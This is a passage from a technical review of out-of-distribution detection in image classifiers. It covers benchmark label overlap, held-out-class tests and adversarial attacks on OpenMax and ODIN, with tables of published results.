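Removing the overlapping images lowered the share of unknown images that a vision transformer accepted. On Species, the share fell by about 26 percentage points with the softmax score and 33 with a detector based on the distance from class means. The overlap had therefore made the distance-based detector's lead look smaller than it was.

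Bitterwolf and colleagues checked each of the 5,879 images in NINCO, one of OpenOOD's two near collections, when they built it. The other, SSB-hard, is among the worst in the audit, with 41.6% of its photos overlapping the known classes. A detector that treated those photos like other known photos, and separated all the rest perfectly, would have an AUROC of only 79% (58.4% plus half of 41.6%).

However, overlap doesn't explain why OpenMax and ODIN do worse than the softmax score on near images, because both also do worse on NINCO. It doesn't explain their gains on far images either, because they beat the softmax score on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, the two sets with the least overlap.

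Detecting unseen classes is still hard when the test images are clean. The best detector in the audit accepted 98% of NINCO's photos of Galápagos fur seals, mostly as sea lions, and 84% of its photos of donuts, which it tended to confuse with bagels.

### OpenMax's 360 dropped classes

About 27% of the photos sampled from the classes that Bendale and Boult used as unknown contain an object from a known class. For example, "organ pipe" was dropped, but "organ" remained among the 1,000 known classes. If the sample is representative, roughly 4,000 of the 15,000 photos in OpenMax's test were wrongly labeled unknown, which is more than the 3,450 images by which OpenMax beat the best softmax threshold.

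The audit did not rerun OpenMax, so the effect of these errors on the comparison can only be inferred. The softmax threshold was tested on the same photos, so the errors could have favored either method. OpenMax tends to reject photos with several objects. The errors made it look better by comparison if it rejected more of the overlapping photos than the softmax threshold did, and worse if it accepted more of them under a correct label.

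The overlap probably exaggerated the gap that Bendale and Boult found between fooling images and unseen classes. They attributed the gap to dropped classes that resemble known ones, but about a quarter of the photos actually contained a known class.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect on a modern network, EVA02-L. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known photos, the best of 21 post-hoc detectors for each set of images accepted 11.9% of the photos of dropped classes before cleaning and 7.2% of the cleaned sample. EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that probably includes many of the dropped classes, so those classes may not have been new to it.

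### Separate datasets or held-out classes

Ahmed and Courville object to treating a whole second dataset as unknown, as Liang and colleagues mostly did. A program that recognizes objects should flag new kinds of objects, not images that differ only in camera or compression method. With separate datasets, researchers may be "only getting better at distinguishing such idiosyncrasies".

Whether the objection applies depends on what the detector is for. Someone who wants to know when photos start arriving from a faulty camera would want the second kind of alarm. Ahmed and Courville accept this in principle, since they argue that out-of-distribution detection has no clear meaning without a specified task.

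Their alternative is to hold out one class of a dataset, train on the rest, and test whether the detector can find the missing class. They repeat this for every class and average the results. They use CIFAR-10, STL-10 (which also has ten kinds of object), and five groups of closely related ImageNet classes.

They tested ODIN with a temperature of 1000 and a perturbation size of 0.00005 throughout, because they considered it unrealistic to tune them on unknown images. The table gives the average precision, which approximates the area under the precision-recall curve with unknown images as the positives. Random guessing would give an average precision equal to the share of unknown images in the test.

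| Images | Classes | Guessing | Softmax score | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 34.9% | 36.6% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 21.1% | 22.3% |
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.6% |

ODIN leads in every row, but only by about half a point to three points. It did worse than the softmax score when the class left out of CIFAR-10 was automobiles or dogs. These results are better for ODIN than OpenOOD's near results, where it trails, but the metrics differ. The perturbation was also so small here that nearly all of the gain must come from the temperature. ODIN is at best a slight improvement when the source of the images is held constant.

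These tests are small, like other splits of a single dataset. The spider test has 300 images, of which only 50 show the missing species, so failing to detect one of them lowers recall by two percentage points.

Ahmed and Courville consider OpenMax's test closer to real use than most, but they advise against relying on one fixed set of unseen classes, because it may happen to suit a particular method. The open-set tests in *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the suite, average over five splits into seen and unseen classes, probably for a similar reason.

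Wang and colleagues tried to keep the two kinds of change apart in a large-scale benchmark. Outlier Exposure, which trains the network on extra images from outside the known classes, had been the best method on the standard small tests but struggled on this benchmark. Scores that depend on the magnitude of the network's features did consistently well. Results from small tests, however they are built, are therefore weak evidence about large classifiers.

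### Learning to recognize a dataset

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much a detector gains from learning what is peculiar to one collection of unknown images. They scored each detector twice on the same half of a collection, once after fitting it using the other half and once after fitting it using only other collections. They call the difference between the two AUROCs the inflation.

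The experiments covered 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100, using most of OpenOOD's test collections. The reference point was VarRatio, a score with nothing to tune that compares an image's distance from the nearest class mean with how much its distances from all the class means vary. Each pair in the table gives the AUROC after fitting on the same collection, then the AUROC after fitting on others.

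| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.1% → 89.1% | 80.8% → 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% → 89.4% | 82.3% → 80.8% |
| A linear score on 13 summaries of the class distances | 92.1% → 90.2% | 85.2% → 80.4% |
| A linear score on all the features | 98.9% → 91.7% | 94.5% → 74.7% |

The most flexible linear detector seems to beat VarRatio by almost 14 points on CIFAR-100, but it is six points worse than VarRatio on a collection it was not trained on. Researchers cannot detect this problem by testing only on new images from the training collection.

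The number of fitted parameters matters less than whether the detector's inputs identify which known class an image resembles. Lee and Kang fitted linear detectors to an image's distances from all the class means, first in a fixed class order and then with the same distances sorted by size. Sorting reduced the inflation from 8.3 points to 3.1 on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100. With a fixed order, a detector fitted on plant photos can learn to flag anything close to the "daisy" class, which doesn't help it detect unfamiliar furniture.

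For linear detectors, they derive a formula:

inflation = L × (1 − cos θ)

L is the distance between the average known image and the average image in the tested collection, scaled by the spread of the data. θ is the angle between that shift and the average shift for the other collections. Inflation here means the loss of separation between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations.

The 13 summaries have an average L of 1.61 and an average cosine of 0.891, so the formula gives a predicted inflation of about 0.18. Thirteen random combinations of features average 0.55 and 0.403, which gives about 0.33. The summaries shift farther but inflate less because different collections shift them in nearly the same direction. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation.

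The comparison doesn't include OpenMax or ODIN. The closest case to ODIN is the method with a single constant, where tuning on the test collection inflated the AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. The inflation disappeared when Lee and Kang chose the constant on a separate validation collection, as OpenOOD does. ODIN has two such settings, so tuning them on the test collection probably added little to its AUROC. This agrees with the original paper, where ODIN's settings transferred well.

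The findings are another reason to doubt OpenMax's poor result in OD-test. Shafaei and colleagues added a linear classifier that took OpenMax's class probabilities as input in a fixed order, and classifiers that use this kind of input transfer badly to new collections.

### Unknown images from inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues took unknown images from the labeling mistakes in ImageNet's own validation set, so these images have the same origin as the known ones. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabeled all 50,000 validation photos and assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. Two annotators examined each of these, using a language model's description, a reverse image search, the original label and examples of similar classes. A third joined them when they disagreed.

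They agreed that 655 photos show something outside the 1,000 classes, and they named what each one shows. One is of a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labeled an electric ray. The 655 photos cover 522 classes, and slightly more than half show a close relative of the original label, such as a different breed of dog. Another 962 photos contain a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous.

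The researchers tested eight networks trained on ImageNet labels, each with 21 post-hoc detectors. The best of the 168 combinations still accepted 64.4% of the unknown photos at the threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. It used a variant of RMDS on DINOv3, a network with 6.7 billion parameters. The table compares the new set with older ones, using the best of the 21 detectors for each entry. Each entry gives the share of unknown photos accepted, then the AUROC after a slash.

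| Unknown images | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax's 360 dropped classes | 55.0% / 86.9% | 11.9% / 97.0% |
| NINCO | 59.4% / 86.5% | 16.9% / 96.7% |
| SSB-hard | 73.1% / 78.3% | 33.1% / 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% / 74.2% | 65.0% / 84.2% |

With 655 images, the margin of error on the share accepted is under four points, much smaller than the gap between Fi-ImageNet-1k and the other sets for EVA02-L. The 21 detectors include the softmax score but not OpenMax or ODIN. The softmax score accepted 85.8% of the unknown photos with ResNet-50 and 70.5% with EVA02-L. Even the best detector, picked in hindsight, improved on it by less than six points with either network.

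Fi-ImageNet-1k overstates how often a detector would miss an ordinary unfamiliar object. The people who first labeled ImageNet mislabeled every photo in it, so the set is a sample of the hardest cases. It also leaves out photos of objects that the annotators could not name.

Rozumnyi and colleagues got better results by giving networks trained on images and text a list of class names outside ImageNet and checking whether a photo matched one of these better than the known names. When a language model suggested names closely related to the known classes, the best network accepted about 51% of the unknown photos as known. With the 522 correct names, it accepted 6%. That network's features can evidently separate most of these photos from known ones, but only if someone supplies a good guess at the unknown classes, which OpenMax and ODIN don't have.

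The 655 photos also affect the older tests, which count them as known. OpenMax's test used the same 50,000 validation photos, so a detector should have rejected at least 1.3% of its known images. A perfect detector would therefore have appeared to raise false alarms, although this error is much smaller than the one among the dropped classes.

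## Tests with deliberately altered images

Apart from the fooling images in OpenMax's test, nobody designed the images discussed so far to deceive a network. Someone who wants to get past a detector can do so in ways that ordinary test collections don't measure. Changes to pixel values that are too small for a person to notice can change a network's label, and researchers have used such changes, and some visible ones, in three kinds of test:

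- **A known object read as another class.** The researcher alters a photo of a shark, for example, until the network labels it a scuba diver.
- **An unseen object accepted as known.** The researcher alters a photo of something outside the training classes until the detector lets it through.
- **Outliers generated to find weak spots.** A program searches through many plausible pictures of unseen objects for the ones that a detector most confidently accepts.

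A deliberately altered image of a shark still shows a shark, so researchers disagree about whether a detector of unseen classes should flag it. Under any definition, a detector that accepts an image of an unseen object has failed.

### The shark and the scuba diver

OpenMax rejects fooling images because they match a class's top logit but not the rest of its activation vector. Bendale and Boult expected it to reject many altered photos for the same reason. An altered photo has almost the same pixels as the original, but its activation vector can be far from the mean of the class it is mistaken for.

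"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" gives the example of a hammerhead shark photo that AlexNet labelled a scuba diver after nearly invisible changes. OpenMax rejected the altered photo but accepted a slightly blurred version of it as a hammerhead, with a probability of 0.79. The paper suggests removing small noise in this way as one possible response to a rejected image.

"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" concedes that OpenMax would fail if someone altered an image of a hammerhead shark to look like a great white shark, because the mean activation vector does not capture such fine differences.

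"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" reports no systematic test on altered images because the result would depend on which pairs of classes were chosen. Most random pairs are very different, so OpenMax would probably reject most images altered from one class to the other. With the most similar pairs, it would accept most of them. Bendale and Boult knew of no "meaningful distribution" of altered images to guide the choice. Even so, they could have reported results for similar and dissimilar pairs separately. The paper lists "obvious errors from adversarial images" among the things its experiments analyze, but its evidence is essentially one example, involving a shark.

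The argument also assumes that whoever alters the image is trying to change only the label. Someone who knows how OpenMax works can target the whole activation vector. Theorem 1 does not protect against this, because it covers only activation space.

### A direct test of OpenMax

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) tested this possibility in *Adversarial Robustness*. They used GoogLeNet, which was trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes as AlexNet, once with softmax and once with OpenMax. Boult is also one of OpenMax's two authors.

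The tests started from twelve images. Eight were photos that both OpenMax and softmax labelled correctly, including a marmot, a stingray and a wine bottle. The other four were unrecognizable. Two were patterned fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues, and two were random noise. OpenMax rejected all four before any alteration, while softmax gave them labels such as "coral reef" and "velvet".

The researchers then tried to alter each image so that the network would label it as each of the other known classes in turn, which took about 1,000 attempts per image. One kind of alteration was meant to produce a high logit for the target class and low logits for all the others, and the second kind was meant to match the target class's mean activation vector. The table gives the average share of attempts in which the network assigned the target label.

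| Starting images | Aim of the alteration | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight known objects | Target class only | 99.9% | 81.2% |
| Eight known objects | Mean activation vector | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Four unrecognizable images | Target class only | 99.6% | 77.3% |
| Four unrecognizable images | Mean activation vector | 96.0% | 95.9% |

OpenMax resisted about a fifth of the attempts that aimed only at the class, from 9% for the wine bottle to 35% for the marmot. Its advantage disappeared when the alteration accounted for the mean activation vector. The changes remained very small, and the altered versions of the eight photos averaged at least 0.988 on a visual similarity scale where 1 means identical.

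These results are worse for OpenMax than Bendale and Boult's concession about nearby classes suggests. The attempts covered all the known classes, most of which have little in common with a marmot or a wine bottle. So most of the successful alterations must have moved an image to a distant class, where Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to work.

Rozsa and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the image did not reach the target label within 500 steps, so the failures in the table are not all rejections. Some images might have kept their old label or received a third one. The test also left out OpenMax's rejection threshold. OpenMax labelled the original stingray image correctly with 92% probability, but labelled the altered image a "goldfish" with only 29%, and a threshold could have rejected the altered image. However, the program stopped as soon as the label changed, so the test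 doesn't show how much higher the probability could have gone.

Keeping OpenMax's stored means secret would probably not protect it much. Rozsa and colleagues conjecture that averages computed from a few correctly labelled pictures of the target class would serve an attacker about as well.

### OpenMax on a vision transformer

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, altered images to mislead the detector rather than to change the predicted label. They lowered the detector's scores for known images, raised them for unknown images, or did both, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 256 brightness levels. The table gives the AUROC for a vision transformer with CIFAR-10 as the known images, averaged over eight collections of unknown images.

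| Altered images | Softmax score | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 98.4% |
| Known only | 44.8% | 34.6% |
| Unknown only | 17.2% | 29.1% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.4% |

When both the known and unknown images were altered, almost every unknown image scored higher than almost every known one. OpenMax was somewhat more robust than the softmax score when only the unknown images were altered, and less robust when only the known ones were. This fits its design, because an unknown image needs more than one high logit to imitate a class, while many different changes can move a known image away from its class mean.

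### How many altered images ODIN misses

ODIN accepts images with high scores, so an alteration that makes the network very confident in a wrong label also tends to make ODIN accept the image. ODIN's own, much smaller pixel change is unlikely to reverse this effect, since it also raises the score.

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested ODIN on deliberately altered images, using the DenseNet that Liang and colleagues had released and their settings for CIFAR-10. ODIN detected more than 78% of the unaltered images in every unknown collection. They then altered the images so that the network would confidently give each one a randomly chosen label. They did not design the alterations to evade ODIN specifically.

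*A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Song, Sehwag and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same group, took the detector's score into account and used a 28-layer Wide ResNet. The table shows the share of unknown images that ODIN accepted in each study, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known ones.

| Unknown images | Sehwag and colleagues, up to 8 levels | Sehwag and colleagues, up to 16 levels | Song and colleagues, unaltered | Song and colleagues, up to 8 levels |
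|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 24.7% | 100% |
| VOC12 (everyday objects) | 74.4% | 97.4% | 17.8% | 100% |
| Photos from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 28.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 13.3% | 99.6% |
| Uniform noise | – | – | 12.1% | 73.1% |

ODIN's success against altered Gaussian noise depended on the network. Sehwag and colleagues also tested ODIN on a Wide ResNet, where it missed nearly all of the altered noise. The two studies used different networks and methods, so the table doesn't show how much targeting the detector strengthened the attack.

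Much smaller changes are enough when both groups of images are altered. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) changed each pixel value by at most one brightness level. They tuned ODIN on random noise and averaged the results over six unknown collections. Li is also one of ODIN's authors, while Chen is a different person from the Chen who led the paper on PRO. FPR is defined as in the ODIN paper.

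| Known images | Softmax score, FPR | ODIN, FPR | Softmax score, AUROC | ODIN, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 1.1% → 97.6% | 1.4% → 75.9% | 98.5% → 73.3% | 98.8% → 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.7% → 100% | 25.8% → 93.5% | 91.6% → 10.3% | 93.9% → 28.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.7% → 100% | 58.8% → 98.9% | 71.9% → 2.4% | 83.6% → 21.0% |

ODIN outperformed the softmax score throughout, but it did worse than random guessing on both CIFAR collections. Its advantage may also be partly due to how the images were altered. The alterations targeted the network's ordinary softmax probabilities, not ODIN's score at a temperature of 1000, so they may have harmed the softmax score more.

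### Known objects with the wrong label

Chen and colleagues again altered known images by at most one brightness level, this time to mislead only the classifier. ODIN flagged 4.0% of these images on CIFAR-10 and 0.7% on CIFAR-100. Its threshold flags 5% of unaltered known images, so ODIN was less likely to flag the altered ones.

Chen and colleagues consider this the correct result, because the images still show known objects and so remain in-distribution. Other researchers want detectors to flag altered images. *TriScore* (2026), which proposes a new post-hoc detector, aims to separate altered ImageNet photos from ordinary ones and reports these results separately from those for near and far images. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) examined 16 detectors, including ODIN but not OpenMax, on such images.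 They rated only two as even partly robust, and both measure distances from class means in the network's features.

A low softmax score can indicate an ordinary mistake, but deliberately altered images tend to get high scores. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured how well the softmax score separates altered images from unaltered ones. The AUROC fell from 37% when pixel values changed by up to 2 brightness levels to 10.5% at 4 levels and 2.3% at 8, because the stronger alterations made the network extremely confident in the wrong class.

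The same paper proposes a score based on how stable the network's decision is when the image changes slightly. This score did much better, with AUROCs of 83%, 80% and 73%. But the paper calls success against an attack that ignores the detector "weak evidence", and detection collapsed when the alterations were also designed to produce a stable decision, although fewer of those alterations changed the label.

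Azizmalayeri and colleagues found a similar gap in OSAD, a network trained to resist altered images. Its AUROC for detecting unknown images was 81% when the alterations targeted the classifier and 54% when they targeted the detector. Bendale and Boult's shark image was the weaker kind of test because its alteration targeted AlexNet's label, not OpenMax.

### Generated outliers

Invisible changes to thousands of pixel values are unlikely to occur by accident. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) searched for failures among more natural variations. They rotated, shifted, stretched or recoloured pictures of unseen objects, or generated new pictures with a neural network trained on such pictures. For each starting point, a program tried about 2,000 variations and kept the one the detector rated most familiar.

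They tested neither OpenMax nor ODIN. The table shows the AUROC for four of their detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the known images and house numbers as the unknown ones.

| Detector | Original photos | Rotated, shifted or stretched | Recoloured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| GOOD | 94.3% | 56.5% | 66.4% | 51.5% |
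| CSI | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

Three of these detectors seem almost perfect on the original photos, but their performance differs greatly under the search. Outlier Exposure is the closest to the methods discussed here because it thresholds the softmax score. GOOD's training makes it resistant to tiny pixel changes, but simple rotations and shifts reduced its performance almost to chance.

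The figures are for the worst variation found for each starting point, so they don't measure how often a detector would miss an ordinary rotated photo. The generator sometimes produced noise instead of a realistic picture. Yoon and colleagues kept those images because they were clearly not CIFAR-10 objects.

### Resistance and ordinary detection

The usual defence is adversarial training. Song and colleagues found that it reduced the share of altered unknown images that ODIN accepted to between 32% and 66%. However, it also made ODIN much worse at rejecting *unaltered* unknown images. ODIN accepted 65% to 100% of them after adversarial training, compared with 12% to 30% with the ordinary network.

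ODIN accepted unaltered images more often than altered ones in all six collections, so an adversary who only wanted to get past ODIN would have done better to leave the images unaltered. This is possible because the alterations also had to produce a chosen label. The lower figures therefore overstate how well the retrained network resists such an adversary.

OpenMax also gained from a specially trained network. When both known and unknown images were altered, its AUROC was 41.5%, which was one of the best results among the earlier defences that Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested but still worse than guessing. Their own detector, which requires training a separate network to tell known images from unknown ones, reached 69.3% on the altered images and 94.3% on unaltered ones. *HALO* (2025) also relies on training to resist alterations, so neither method is post-hoc.

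Detecting ordinary unseen classes and resisting a deliberate adversary are different properties, and improving one can damage the other. Neither original paper demonstrated resistance. Bendale and Boult tested one altered image of a shark and fooling images designed to deceive softmax rather than OpenMax, and Liang and colleagues tested no images altered to deceive ODIN. This gap matters little for sorting wildlife photos, where nobody is trying to deceive the classifier. But users of a content filter may have a reason to get images past it, so high detection rates on ordinary photos are no evidence that the filter is secure.
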